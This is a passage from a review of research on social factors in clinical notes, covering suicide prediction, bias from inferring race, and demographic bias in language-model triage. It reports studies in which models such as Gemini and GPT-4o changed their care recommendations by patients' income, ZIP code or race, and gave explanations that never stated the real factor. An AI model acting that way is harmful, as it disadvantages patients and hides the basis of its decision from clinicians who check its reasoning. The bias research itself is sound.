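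Guevara's and Khan's teams both compared their software with annotators who had read the same notes, so a fact that the patient never mentioned or that nobody wrote down does not count as a miss. Gregory and colleagues (2025), also in Razzano's review, tested coded data more strictly by asking 1,550 patients in three health systems about their needs directly. Hand-written rules and a machine-learning model with 78 coded variables each matched the patients' answers fairly well at best. Notes would probably match the answers more closely, but a high score against annotators does not prove this.

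### Suicide among veterans

Mitra and colleagues ran one of the largest tests of whether social factors improve suicide prediction. They began with 17.3 million hospital discharges of 2,987,006 US veterans between October 2009 and September 2015. To predict suicide within 180 days of discharge, they matched each of the 7,778 discharges followed by a suicide in that period with five that were not. Their first models used demographic details, past suicide attempts and codes for diagnoses, procedures and drugs. The team then added social factors and tested the models on the final year's discharges.

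Adding the social factors raised the best model's AUROC from 83.57% to 84.25% and its AUPRC from 57.38% to 59.87%. The AUROC gain means that, in 1,000 pairs of one discharge followed by suicide and one not, the model would rank about seven more pairs correctly. The AUPRC rose more, but it depends on how common the outcome is. One in six discharges in the matched sample was followed by suicide, compared with about one in 2,000 in practice, so the AUPRC would be far lower in a clinic.

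Mitra's team corrected for this when estimating how many alarms would be true. Among the discharges the model ranked highest, 1.07% were followed by suicide when the model used the social factors and 0.91% when it didn't. If VA staff followed up 10,000 flagged discharges, 107 would be true alarms instead of 91. Those 16 additional chances to prevent a death would be well worth having if the follow-up works, though nearly all the flags would still be false alarms.

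Not all of that gain came from notes. The best-scoring inputs also included the area deprivation index, which ranks neighbourhoods by income, education, employment and housing, and which the team looked up from each veteran's address. The team tried six mixtures of social data over several time spans, from the week before discharge to the previous two years, and reported the mixture that scored best, which tends to exaggerate a gain. Across the 12 combinations of model and prediction window, factors from notes alone did best in six and coded social factors in four.

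Some of the same researchers repeated the analysis on newer data in *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* (Yang, Mitra and colleagues, 2025). The data covered 414,043 psychiatric stays, 629 of which were followed by suicide within 180 days of discharge. The researchers used a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to process a year of each patient's codes and events in order. They also tested a combination of older methods. The table gives the AUROC for each set of inputs.

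| Inputs | Older methods | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Codes for diagnoses, procedures and drugs, plus demographic details | 56.7% | 62.1% |
| The same, plus Z-codes | 57.5% | 62.9% |
| The same, plus Z-codes and nine social factors from notes | 58.5% | 63.9% |
| Codes and demographic details, plus the neighbourhood index only | 58.5% | 63.7% |

Notes raised both models' scores by one percentage point. But the neighbourhood index, without Z-codes or notes, did as well as Z-codes and notes together, within the usual variation between runs. Adding the index to everything else did not improve the scores. For this outcome, a hospital could have got nearly all of the gain from patients' addresses. Yang and colleagues suggest that notes also add little because hardship often leads to suicide through depression, addiction or chronic illness, which the codes already record.

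Their estimates of patients flagged are best disregarded. They report that the fifth of patients with the highest scores included 91.1% of those who died within 180 days. That would require an AUROC of at least 73%, but they report 64%, so at least one of the figures is wrong.

Neighborhood data from patients' addresses do not always improve predictions. Ren, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders*, predicted readmission within 30 days at four hospitals in one Boston health system. In a side analysis, they added insurance type and the household income, poverty and education levels of the patient's postcode area. Performance barely changed, except that one of the two models at Massachusetts General Hospital improved from an AUROC of 67.8% to 70.6%. Coded predictors also related to readmission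 differently across hospitals, with longer stays associated with more readmissions at two of them and fewer at Massachusetts General. Ren's team expects notes to do better than these variables but had not yet tested this.

### Six factors in the emergency department

The largest gain comes from a narrower group of patients. Lee, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Note–Extracted Psychosocial Factors for Predicting Suicide Attempt Among ED Patients*, studied 4,661 people who had gone to emergency departments in Tennessee with suicidal thoughts and been sent home. Lee's team started with the suicide-risk score that Vanderbilt University Medical Center already calculates from coded data and added six factors from earlier notes: homelessness, financial insecurity, chronic stress, social isolation, loneliness and adverse childhood experiences. For each factor, software built a list of related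 phrases and scored each note by how closely its wording matched them. The outcome was a suicide attempt within 90 days.

| | Coded score | Six factors | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nashville, AUROC | 64.5% | 72.6% | 73.4% |
| Nashville, AUPRC | 8.3% | 11.7% | 12.2% |
| Nashville, attempts among patients flagged | 5 of 32 | 9 of 32 | 9 of 32 |
| Rural hospitals, AUROC | 54.7% | 68.5% | 68.0% |
| Rural hospitals, AUPRC | 2.9% | 5.7% | 5.4% |
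| Rural hospitals, attempts among patients flagged | 2 of 34 | 5 of 34 | 4 of 34 |

Lee and colleagues flagged roughly the 10% of patients with the highest predicted risk. In the Nashville test group, the coded score flagged about 54 people, five of whom went on to attempt suicide. With notes added, the model flagged about 63, nine of whom did. The improvement also held at three rural hospitals not used in training, a check that most studies of this kind skip. They think the coded score does poorly because everyone in this group already has an alarming record, so the codes no longer separate them. That is plausible, and it suggests that notes add most when patients' coded records are too similar to distinguish their risk.

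The comparison still favors the notes. Vanderbilt had trained the coded score on adults, to predict attempts within 30 days, and Lee's team used it unchanged because that is how the hospital runs it. But half of the Nashville patients were under 19, and the weights on the six factors were fitted to those same Nashville patients. The coded score also drew on at most five years of data, whereas the software searched every earlier note. Some of the gain may therefore come from fitting the model to these patients rather than from the notes. The study's very small p-values are not enough to rule this out, because the team retrained its models 250 times and scored every version on the same 32 attempts.

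Chronic stress was by far the strongest of the six factors, while homelessness, financial insecurity, loneliness and isolation had no statistically significant effect of their own. This is a problem for anyone who wants to limit a model to a few checkable facts, because "chronic stress" is more of an impression than "lost his apartment in March."

Whether these gains matter depends on what happens after a patient is flagged. Lee and colleagues cite benchmarks under which 20 to 30% of flagged patients should be true cases before clinicians act, and their model reached 14.3%. Yang's team cites an estimate for primary care with a threshold about a hundred times lower. Under that estimate, cognitive behavioural therapy would be worth its cost if 0.2% of flagged patients were true cases, provided the screening also caught at least 36% of cases.

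### Sixty-five life stories

Ronaghi's team at Stanford used interviews with patients instead of clinicians' notes to try to predict A1C, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past few months. They gave four standard models either 15 ratings that a language model had drawn from the interviews, the results of five blood tests, or both, for 65 patients with type 2 diabetes.

R-squared is the share of the differences in A1C between patients that a model explains. Predicting the average for everyone scores zero, and a model that does worse scores below zero. On patients held out of training, ten of the 12 combinations scored below zero. The best, a simple linear model using only the interview ratings, reached 0.046. A1C in this group had a standard deviation of 1.05 points, so an R-squared of 0.046 would cut the typical error from 1.05 points to about 1.03.

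These results are weak evidence either for or against interviews. Blood tests alone also scored below zero with every model, even though they included glucose, which is closely related to A1C. A study that cannot detect that link is too small to measure the effect of family support. One model scored 0.995 on the patients it was trained on and −0.194 on the others, which means it had memorised the training patients.

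Ronaghi and colleagues then had language models estimate each patient's A1C directly from the interviews, with A1C sorted into low, medium or high. GPT-4o was right for 39 of the 65 patients (60%), but answering "medium" every time would have been right for 43 (66.2%). The other three models did worse than GPT-4o.

GPT-4o correctly identified five of the 11 patients with high A1C, the people a clinic would most want to find, while always guessing "medium" would find none. Its accuracy score doesn't show this advantage. However, GPT-4o labelled none of the 11 patients with low A1C correctly. These models are now old, and newer ones might do better, but any new test should report the accuracy of a constant guess next to the model's.

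### What can inflate or hide a gain

Suppose the doctor in the invented note had added "worried he will be back within the week". A model that uses this sentence will predict readmission better, and in a test on old records the improvement will appear as a benefit of adding notes. But the sentence records a risk the doctor already knew about, and is no evidence that information about housing or money improves prediction. The problem is worse if the model predicts a clinician's decision, such as referral to a social worker, because a note that says "social work to see" already records that decision. Whether using such sentences is a flaw depends on the model's purpose, since a hospital could still find it useful to have clinicians' worries collected in one list. Developers can measure how much a model relies on these sentences by deleting them and scoring the model again.

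Subtler leaks are common. The Stanford team had GPT-4o remove A1C values from the interviews, but left in remarks such as "doctor said pre-diabetic two years ago". In Lee's study, notes supplied the six factors and also 18% of the Nashville suicide attempts. The software that searched for attempts could not inherently distinguish old ones from new ones, so the team set its threshold to make about nine in ten detections correct. A patient whose long record repeatedly mentions an attempt from years ago could therefore score high on stress and also be wrongly counted as having made a new attempt.

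Copied text creates a different leak when the same patient is in both the training and the test data. The model can learn to link phrases that recur in one person's notes with what happened to that person, and the same phrases can then appear in the test data. Ren's team avoided this by keeping each patient wholly in one set or the other. Mitra's team did not, but it also tested its models on patients who were not in the training data. AUROCs for those patients were slightly lower for the longer prediction windows, although the social factors still helped. Copying also makes facts harder to date. Mitra's team compared facts from the last week with facts from the last two years, but a note written last week may repeat a much older sentence.

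Extraction errors usually make the gain from adding notes look smaller than it is. In the earlier example of 1,000 heart-failure patients, 200 are homeless and have a 40% risk of readmission, compared with 15% for the rest. An extractor that finds 150 of the homeless patients and wrongly flags 50 others has an F1 of 0.75, which is typical. The flagged group then has a risk of about 34% and the unflagged group about 17%, which reduces the difference from 25 percentage points to 17. Yang's extractor had an F1 of 0.78, so the notes in that study may have held more predictive information than the model received.

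Extraction errors can also mislead because they are seldom random. *Cross-institution text mining to uncover clinical associations* (Sushil, Butte and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 1,174 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC with hand labels for five social facts. It measured how each fact related to having an order not to resuscitate or intubate, once using the hand labels and once using labels from software with an F1 of about 0.6. For employment, drug use and tobacco, the two sets of labels gave importantly different results. Applying the software to 37,668 admissions made the estimates much more precise and produced two further associations. Nobody could check these because the larger set had no hand labels, and a larger sample does not correct systematic errors.

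Missing documentation is the hardest problem to see. In the same hand-labelled admissions, the notes lacked current employment status for 54% of patients and any information on alcohol for 24%. Among patients whose employment status was known, 46% had a job. A developer who counted missing statuses as "not employed" would conclude that 21% of all patients had a job.

Lee and colleagues gave patients a zero for any factor their notes did not mention, and they acknowledge that this could bias their estimates. The zeros can hide a real effect, because they group lonely people whom nobody asked about loneliness with people who are not lonely. They can also create a false effect. Patients who visit more often have more notes, and so more chances of a mention, and frequent visits may themselves predict a suicide attempt, so the model may partly be measuring how much staff have written.

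Other teams distinguish missing information from the absence of a factor. Yang's extractor sorts each factor into current, past, absent or unknown. *Adaptation of a fair individualized polysocial risk score for hospitalization risk prediction* (2026) gives smoking, alcohol and drug use an "unknown" category instead of a zero, but acknowledges that this makes the factors harder to interpret, since "unknown" may itself become a predictor. If it does, a patient's score can rise or fall because a nurse had no time to ask about these habits.

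### Gaps between groups

An average gain can come almost entirely from the largest group. In Yang's data, 92% of patients were men, and the models ranked women by risk much less accurately than men. The older methods, using only administrative data, had an AUROC of 49.4% for women, which is no better than guessing.

Adding social data improved Yang and colleagues' predictions for both men and women but barely narrowed the gap between them. The transformer's AUROC rose from 61.6% to 64.5% for men and from 55.6% to 58.6% for women, so the gap shrank from 6.0 points to 5.9. With the older methods, it shrank from 7.2 points to 6.7. Yang and colleagues conclude that social data made their models fairer because women's scores rose by a larger percentage than men's, but the same gain in points is always a larger percentage of a lower score.

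The same study found no significant differences between racial groups once the model had social data. It had little chance of finding any for Asian veterans, who made up 1.1% of the cohort. If they died by suicide at the average rate, they would account for about seven of the 629 cases, and fewer would be left for testing because the team used most of the data for training.

*Role and Use of Race in AI/ML Models Related to Health* (Were, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model by Segar and colleagues that predicts death in hospital. Adding location, income, wealth, language and education narrowed a racial gap by making the model more accurate for Black patients. Were and colleagues also warn that extra variables bring noise if their information is invalid. That is a particular risk with notes, where the quality of the information may differ between groups.

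In *Build fair machine learning models to predict adverse outcomes for heart failure* (2026), the direction of the gap depended on the type of heart failure. Among patients who went on to have a bad outcome, the model missed Black patients about 22% less often than White patients in one type, and Hispanic patients about 22% more often than White patients in the other. The researchers did not test whether the gain in accuracy from social data could be due to chance, and some of their social measures described whole counties, so the study gives little evidence of how the added data affected either gap.

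Razzano's review includes mixed results on racial and ethnic differences. Gregory's coded measures of social need were less accurate for Hispanic and non-White patients. Grant and colleagues (2025), who predicted food, money and housing problems from health records, found no meaningful difference between racial and ethnic groups. Sato's software detected drug use in patients from minority groups whom codes and laboratory markers had tended to miss, so using the text narrowed a gap in detection. Razzano rated 15 of the 17 studies at high risk of bias, mostly because nobody had tested the models at another hospital.

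The model that extracts social information from notes can also treat groups differently before any prediction is made. Guevara's team had GPT-4 insert words for race, ethnicity and gender into invented sentences about patients' lives, so that "widower" became "Hispanic widower", and checked whether the models still assigned the same social label, as they should have. For adverse circumstances, the team's own trained models changed the label in 9.9% of pairs and the ChatGPT models of the time in 18.2%. Words for Black patients changed the label most often, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

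## Whether notes reveal race and class after the words are removed

Deleting every word that states a patient's race before a model reads the notes may not prevent racial bias, because a program can often guess race from the remaining text. The guess does no harm by itself, but it makes proxy discrimination possible, in which a model trained on decisions that favoured one group repeats that bias without being told which group each patient belongs to.

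### How a model repeats a bias without being told the group

Suppose a hospital trains a model on its doctors' past decisions about strong painkillers. The records cover 1,000 White and 1,000 Black patients, all in equal pain. Doctors gave the drugs to 80% of the White patients and 60% of the Black patients, so the label is biased. The hospital has removed race from the data, but nurses wrote "pale" in the notes of 60% of the White patients and 20% of the Black patients, for reasons unrelated to pain.

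The word "pale" appears in the notes of 600 White and 200 Black patients. Doctors treated 480 of these White patients and 120 of these Black patients, or 75% overall. The word is missing for 400 White and 800 Black patients, of whom doctors treated 320 and 480, or 67% overall. The model therefore scores patients with the word at 75% and everyone else at 67%, which gives White patients an average score of 71.7% and Black patients 68.3%.

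That gap of 3.3 points is a sixth of the doctors' 20 points, because one word is weak evidence of race. Each further clue to race in the notes brings the gap closer to 20 points. A cutoff can widen it further. If the hospital offers painkillers only to patients who score above 70%, the patients who get them are those whose notes contain "pale", which is 60% of White patients and 20% of Black patients. That gap of 40 points is twice the doctors' gap.

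The same thing can happen with class, through clues such as an address, a job or a missed bus. In every case, the mechanism requires both a biased label and text that differs between the groups. Deleting race words leaves the label unchanged and removes only the most obvious differences in the text.

### What nurses' notes give away

Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, measured how much information about race remains in clinical notes after words that indicate it are deleted. They used 4.2 million nursing notes on 57,839 patients who described themselves as Black or White. About half of the patients came from the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC data and half from Columbia University Medical Center in New York. The team trained a simple model to predict race, reviewed the words it relied on most, and deleted those that named race, such as "African-American",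 "Creole" and "Caucasian". The New York notes still contained identifying details, so the team also deleted area codes, neighbourhoods and hospitals that pointed to race.

The team then trained new models to predict race from the redacted notes of 70% of the patients and tested them on the other 30%, repeating this with ten random splits. The best model counted words across all of a patient's notes, and its AUROC was 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. The AUROC stayed above 0.7 for every illness and ward the team checked. The model would often be wrong about an individual, but the worked example above shows that even weak guesses shift average scores.

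Earlier researchers reached only 0.62 on MIMIC notes when they tried to separate White patients from everyone else. Adam and colleagues think that combining all the other groups hid the differences.

The team also deleted more words. The Boston AUROC fell to 0.76 without the common words about skin, and was still 0.73 without the 25 most predictive words for each race.

Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to guess race from ten redacted Boston notes, five on Black patients and five on White patients. The physicians were right 54% of the time and called about three-quarters of their answers complete guesses. When they claimed to have "some idea", they did worse, at 40%, though this rests on 43 answers. The researchers conclude that a physician supervising a model probably couldn't tell if it was relying on race.

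This is a reasonable conclusion, but the experiment does not show that software beats doctors on the same text. The team had chosen the ten notes so that the model was right on four, wrong on four and unsure about two, which means it did no better than chance either. The model with the AUROC of 0.83 also used an average of 24 notes per patient.

Leaving out the notes altogether would not hide race either. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, found that models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

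### Medical clues and descriptive clues

A model may predict race from words that appear in notes for sound medical reasons, so Adam and colleagues examined the most predictive words to see whether they had a medical explanation.

| Clue in the notes | Points to | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| "sickle", "asthma", "hypertension" | Black patients | These illnesses are more common among them |
| "Baptist", "Bible" | Black patients | Religion |
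| "kosher", "Hebrew", "Russian" | White patients | Religion and language |
| "reddened", "pale", "bruising" | White patients | Staff may miss these signs on darker skin |
| "husband", among married women | White patients (64% against 50%) | Unclear |
| "difficult stick" | Black patients (2.4% against 1.1%) | Veins that are hard to get a needle into |
| "very difficult" | Black patients (4.9% against 3.9%) | Possibly the nurse's opinion of the patient |

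Using the information in the first row is clinically justified. A model that predicts complications of sickle cell disease needs data on who has the disease, and deleting "sickle" to hide race would harm mainly Black patients.

The skin words are more worrying. Adam and colleagues see no clinical reason for bruises and rashes to be less common in Black patients, and they note that dermatology textbooks show few examples on darker skin. Patients in intensive care often can't move, so unnoticed redness can turn into a wound. A model trained on these notes to predict skin damage would probably underestimate it in Black patients, because clinicians had recorded fewer of the early signs. Deleting the words would hide evidence of this gap in care without closing it.

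The way staff describe people also gives clues to their race. In several cases, adding a positive description of the family, such as "Loving and caring, independent with cares", changed a language model's guess from Black to White. In New York, "demanding" appeared in the notes of 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of White patients. Stigmatising wording is therefore one signal of race, but the words in the table show that notes without it can still reveal race.

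### The simulated treatment gap

Adam and colleagues then tested whether a model would use this hidden information to repeat a bias. They used real notes but synthetic treatment decisions. From the Boston data, they took 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults and randomly gave half of them an imaginary condition that called for treatment, so need was equal in both groups. They then assigned the treatment unfairly. In the mildest version, 80% of the White patients and 70% of the Black patients who needed treatment received it.

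A model was trained to predict the treatment from the redacted notes and whether the patient had the condition. When the training data had a 10% racial gap in treatment, the model recommended the treatment about 3% less often for Black patients, averaged over 100 runs. With a 30% gap, it did so nearly 10% less often. The model passed on only about a third of the bias, probably because it could not identify race perfectly.

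In practice, the problem could be larger or smaller. Because the team assigned the condition at random, the notes could not help the model identify who needed treatment, and race was the only useful information it could learn from them. Real notes also contain information about who needs treatment. A model that can identify patients in pain from their notes would gain less from clues about race, unless staff describe pain differently in the two groups. However, real gaps in treatment can be large. Adam and colleagues cite research in which Black patients in emergency departments were about 30% less likely than White patients to get painkillers for acute pain.

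### Associations inside language models

A large language model that answers questions directly needs no local labels, so it doesn't learn a hospital's biased decisions from them. But it has learned from its training text to associate groups of people with illnesses, behaviour and treatment.

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for these associations inside two of Google's Gemma 2 models. SAEs split a model's internal numbers into thousands of features that each respond to a particular theme. They ran the models on MIMIC discharge summaries of Black and White patients. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. In the larger model, a single feature separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.72. It responded to "African American" and to conditions relatively common in Black patients, but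 also to cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

Ahsan and Wallace then artificially strengthened this feature while asking the models whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening the corresponding feature for White patients changed little. The models had to state the patient's race at the top of each answer and usually gave the one the researchers had induced, but none of their explanations mentioned race as a reason. No real note would strengthen the feature this much, so the experiment shows that the association exists but not how much it matters in ordinary use.

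Models also guess race wrongly. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, gave three small open models sentences from MIMIC notes that hinted at race only through a language or a country, such as a request for an interpreter. Llama 3.1 labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. The other two models made 36 and 21 errors in total. Many of the White patients spoke Russian. If a model acts on guesses like these, a patient can get the treatment the model associates with a group he doesn't belong to.

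### Stated race, income and housing

Mahmud Omar and colleagues ran the largest test of how language models respond to stated identity. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), they gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds but the same medical details, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. Half of the cases were real and half synthetic, according to AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI*.

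The models more often recommended CT or MRI scans for high-income patients and no further testing for low-income patients. They also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended mental health assessment six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ patients as for others, and that neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported the differences.

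These effects were uneven in a smaller first version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), which used 500 invented cases and 23 backgrounds. Mental health assessment had by far the largest differences, and GPT-4o was 73.3% more likely to recommend it for a homeless patient than for the same patient with no background given. Only two of the nine models differed significantly between groups in how urgent they rated the case, by about 3%. One model's score for further testing was 7.4% higher for high-income patients.

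These models date from 2024, and newer ones seem to do better when a case states the patient's group outright. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) describes current frontier models as showing some "demographic fairness" on the surface, although stigmatising wording still changes their recommendations. Results also vary considerably between models. In *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, Xing and Gouliev (2026) swapped the patient's race in ten real cases and compared how highly five models ranked the three diagnoses that experts had judged most clinically important. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 showed no significant differences by race, while Gemini 2.5 Pro showed two, Llama 3.3 four and Grok 3 eight. With only ten answers per race for each case, the test could easily have missed small differences.

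Omar's models chose from fixed options, but bias can also appear in longer answers. *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases* (2025) examined 9,600 nursing care plans that GPT-4 wrote for one invented scenario, in which a heart patient becomes upset after a nurse fails to find a vein. Only the patient's age, sex, income, education and home area varied. Plans for low-income patients were 10% less likely to suggest changes to the patient's surroundings. Plans for older patients were 62% more likely to mention family support, which may be sensible. Senior nurses rated most of the 500 plans they checked as good, so a reviewer who read one plan at a time would probably have seen nothing wrong.

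### ZIP codes and ambulances

Real notes often don't state a patient's income, and a test that states it can miss a model that infers it from other details. Wong (2026), in *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, compared stated and inferred income using the same symptoms. Every version described two weeks of constant headache with blurred vision and morning nausea, which can indicate raised pressure inside the skull and need urgent attention in any patient. Some versions added a sentence about insurance, work or housing, while others added only a US ZIP code from a rich or poor area.

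All three models changed their answers when the patient's circumstances were stated. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the patient to the emergency room in 23% of answers when the postcode was "nicer" and 73% when the patient lived in public housing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 63% of answers when the patient had private insurance and in all of them when the patient was uninsured. The evidence for GPT-5.4-mini is much weaker. Its rate ranged only from 87% to 100%, a difference of four answers out of 30 per version. The lowest rate was for a patient with two jobs and no insurance, so the rates don't follow the patient's wealth.

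Given only a ZIP code, Gemini sent 75.1% of patients from poor areas to the emergency room and 63.7% of patients from rich ones. This 11.4-point gap had the same direction in all six pairs of areas and was similar when Wong repeated the test with less randomness in the answers. The other two models showed no reliable difference. Wong's p-values imply that both were already sending at least 98% of patients to the emergency room in this test, so a poor ZIP code had almost no room to raise the rate. A rich ZIP code could still have lowered it, as private insurance did for Claude, but it didn't. Wong did not control for racial make-up, which may have differed between the poor and rich areas, so Gemini may have been responding partly to race.

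None of Gemini's 2,100 answers to the ZIP code questions mentioned income, cost or location. Its explanations repeated the same medical warning signs for rich and poor patients, and only the recommendation changed. Someone who checked the model by reading its explanations would have missed the effect.

Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, tested many more proxies on one older model, GPT-4o-mini. The model rated the urgency of 220 real emergency visits from Boston on a five-level scale. Zhang added a favourable or an unfavourable sentence about each of 32 things that should not affect urgency, such as insurance, missed appointments and living alone. For three-quarters of them, the model's rating differed significantly between the two sentences. For some, both sentences moved the rating in the same direction, so the model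 seemed to be reacting to the topic rather than to what was said about it.

One of the 32 was how the patient got to hospital, and the model rated patients who came by ambulance as more urgent. In the hospital's data, White patients were more likely than Black patients to arrive by ambulance at the same level of urgency. Zhang concludes that the model would rate White patients as more urgent than equally ill Black patients. This follows from the two findings, but Zhang did not measure the gap. The ambulance sentence also included a delay in finding transport, and the car sentence described a patient who had recognised his symptoms promptly. A careful nurse might treat a delay as medically relevant, so the model may have been responding to the delay instead of the ambulance.

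### When a social fact should change care

Some of these changes may be right. An American emergency department must treat people whether or not they can pay, while telling an uninsured patient to see a specialist next week may be useless advice, and doctors consider this when they plan a discharge. Wong takes the objection seriously and does not claim that the emergency referrals were wrong.

Wong still finds Gemini's behaviour hard to defend. A ZIP code describes a neighbourhood, and the patient had said nothing about being unable to pay. Gemini's answer also did not state this assumption, so the patient could not correct it. Above all, these symptoms needed urgent attention in every patient. Gemini sent between 58% and 72% of patients from rich areas to the emergency room, and concerns about access to care do not justify sending a smaller share from poorer areas.

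Three questions help separate a justified change from an unjustified one. The first is whether someone can explain how the fact changes what would help this patient. The man with heart failure in the invented note ran out of tablets because he couldn't afford them, so a cheaper drug would help him. A high income doesn't make a brain scan more likely to find a bleed, so Omar's imaging gap fails this test. The mental health gap is harder to judge, because homelessness is associated with mental illness and a clinic might reasonably offer every homeless patient an assessment. But that would be a deliberate policy the clinic could explain and check, and the same reasoning wouldn't apply to a bisexual patient with a broken wrist.

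It also matters whether the fact is about the patient or only about people like him. If a prediction depends on whether a patient can see a doctor this week, asking him is easier and more accurate than guessing from his ZIP code. Asking also makes the assumption behind the guess visible. If he says that he has a doctor's appointment tomorrow, there is no longer a reason for the model to treat him as poor.

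The last question is whether outcomes support the change. If homeless patients with pneumonia more often come back seriously ill after going home with tablets, a model that recommends admitting them is responding to a real risk. But the model may be copying a habit if the only evidence is that doctors used to admit these patients more often. Outcomes can also mislead, since a patient who never returns to the hospital may have recovered or gone somewhere else.

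A model can still misapply a change that passes the first question. When Gemini was told patients' circumstances, its average rating of symptom severity hardly differed between rich and poor patients (7.8 to 8.0 out of 10). It changed only where they should go, which is the part of the decision that access to care can affect. Rating a poor patient's headache as less dangerous would be a much worse mistake.

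### Why deleting words fails and what else researchers have tried

Deleting words fails to hide race partly because thousands of words each carry a little information about it. After Adam and colleagues removed the 50 strongest clues, the remaining text still predicted race with an AUROC of 0.73. Each further deletion also removes some medical information.

The same problem arises in race-blind charging, which California law provides for. Prosecutors read police reports with race-related details removed, but *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) points out that they may still be able to infer race after a perfect redaction. Some details that correlate with race are worth keeping, so whoever writes the redaction rules has to decide how much information to give up.

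A developer who turns notes into embeddings can try to remove information about race from them. *Debias-CLR* (Agarwal and Banerjee, 2024) did this for heart failure patients and measured how strongly embeddings of their records were associated with ethnicity. On a scale where 1 and −1 are strong associations in opposite directions, the score for diagnostic codes fell from 1 to 0.5. The score for procedure reports went from −1 to 0.3, a weaker association in the opposite direction.

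This kind of correction also has a mathematical limit. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves it for linear methods, which work on group averages. Suppose 40% of Black patients and 20% of White patients in a dataset have high blood pressure, and a model scores everyone with the condition at 0.8 and everyone without it at 0.2, whatever their race. The average score is then 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44 for Black patients and 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 for White patients. The gap of 0.12 is the difference in how common the condition is (0.2) multiplied by the difference in score between patients with and without it (0.6).

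To make the two averages equal, a developer must therefore either give ill and healthy patients the same scores, which makes the model useless, or score equally ill Black and White patients differently. The same choice arises whenever a diagnosis is more common in one group. In this example, even a perfect blood pressure flag without any notes would predict race with an AUROC of 0.60, which is 0.5 plus half of the 0.2 difference in prevalence.

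He and colleagues suggest removing only the differences between people who have the same diagnosis, which leaves whatever the diagnosis reveals. On chest X-rays, their method recovered most of the accuracy lost to a standard correction and revealed about as much extra information as the standard correction did. They tested it on X-rays and celebrity photographs, so its value for notes is unknown. A hospital would also need to know each patient's sensitive attribute to fit the method.

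Researchers have also tried altering the internal layers of language models. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, could switch the sex of every patient in a model's invented case descriptions by altering one layer. The model's representation of race was spread over several layers, and altering them changed patients' race only some of the time.

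Ahsan and Wallace also got mixed results when they switched off the feature for Black patients. When they asked the smaller model to invent cocaine users, the share who were Black fell from 88% to 46%. But on more realistic tasks, such as judging risk from a patient's hospital summary, switching off all the race features they could find changed the model's answers by less than 3%. They suspect that race is mixed up with medical concepts in these tasks, so removing one damages the other. Hu and colleagues had more success correcting their models' wrong guesses about race, at least when they changed the parts of the model tied to explicit race words. Changing the parts tied to languages and countries left much of the error in place, and stronger changes made some models stop giving usable answers.

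Telling the model to ignore the patient's background is the simplest method, and so far it has done about as well as any of the others. In Ahsan and Wallace's realistic tests, telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced bias in four of five tasks. In the fifth, about cocaine, the model overcorrected and became more likely to suspect White patients. In Omar's study, instructions reduced GPT-4o's bias in 67% of cases, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*.

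In Wong's test, a short instruction to judge urgency without regard to job, insurance or address eliminated the 37-point difference between stated circumstances in Claude's judgments and cut the difference in Gemini's from 50 points to 17. Gemini's ZIP code gap fell from 11.4 points to 5.8. The gap narrowed in five of the six pairs of areas but widened in the San Francisco Bay Area, so a hospital could not assume that an instruction tested in one city would work in another.

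## What stigmatising language does to a model's output

A model can use a ZIP code or a request for an interpreter to guess which group a patient belongs to. Stigmatising language, meaning wording that doubts, blames or belittles the patient, gives the model one clinician's opinion of the patient. There is good evidence that such wording changes doctors' decisions, and newer evidence that it changes what language models recommend. Researchers know less about how common it is, because they disagree about which words count. They also know little about whether deleting it makes predictions fairer or just less well informed.

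### Doubt, blame and maligning

Park, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records*, read 600 notes by 138 physicians and found five ways the physicians expressed negative feelings about patients, including disapproval and stereotyping. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, covered three types of stigmatising language and gave a neutral alternative for each example.

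| Type | Effect of the wording | Stigmatising | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | Suggests that the patient's account may be untrue | "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" | "still has 10/10 pain" |
| Blame | Makes missed care the patient's fault and plays down the obstacles | "intermittently noncompliant with his diuretics because of 'trouble' getting to the pharmacy" | Could not always take his diuretics because he had difficulty getting to the pharmacy |
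| Maligning | Belittles the patient or fits him to a stereotype | "is narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently" | Has 8 to 10 pain crises a year and usually needs opioids for them in the emergency department |

In the invented note, "poor historian" expresses doubt, and "non-compliant" blames the man for running out of tablets he could not afford. The types overlap in the phrase containing "trouble", where the quotation marks cast doubt on the reason he gave and the other words blame him.

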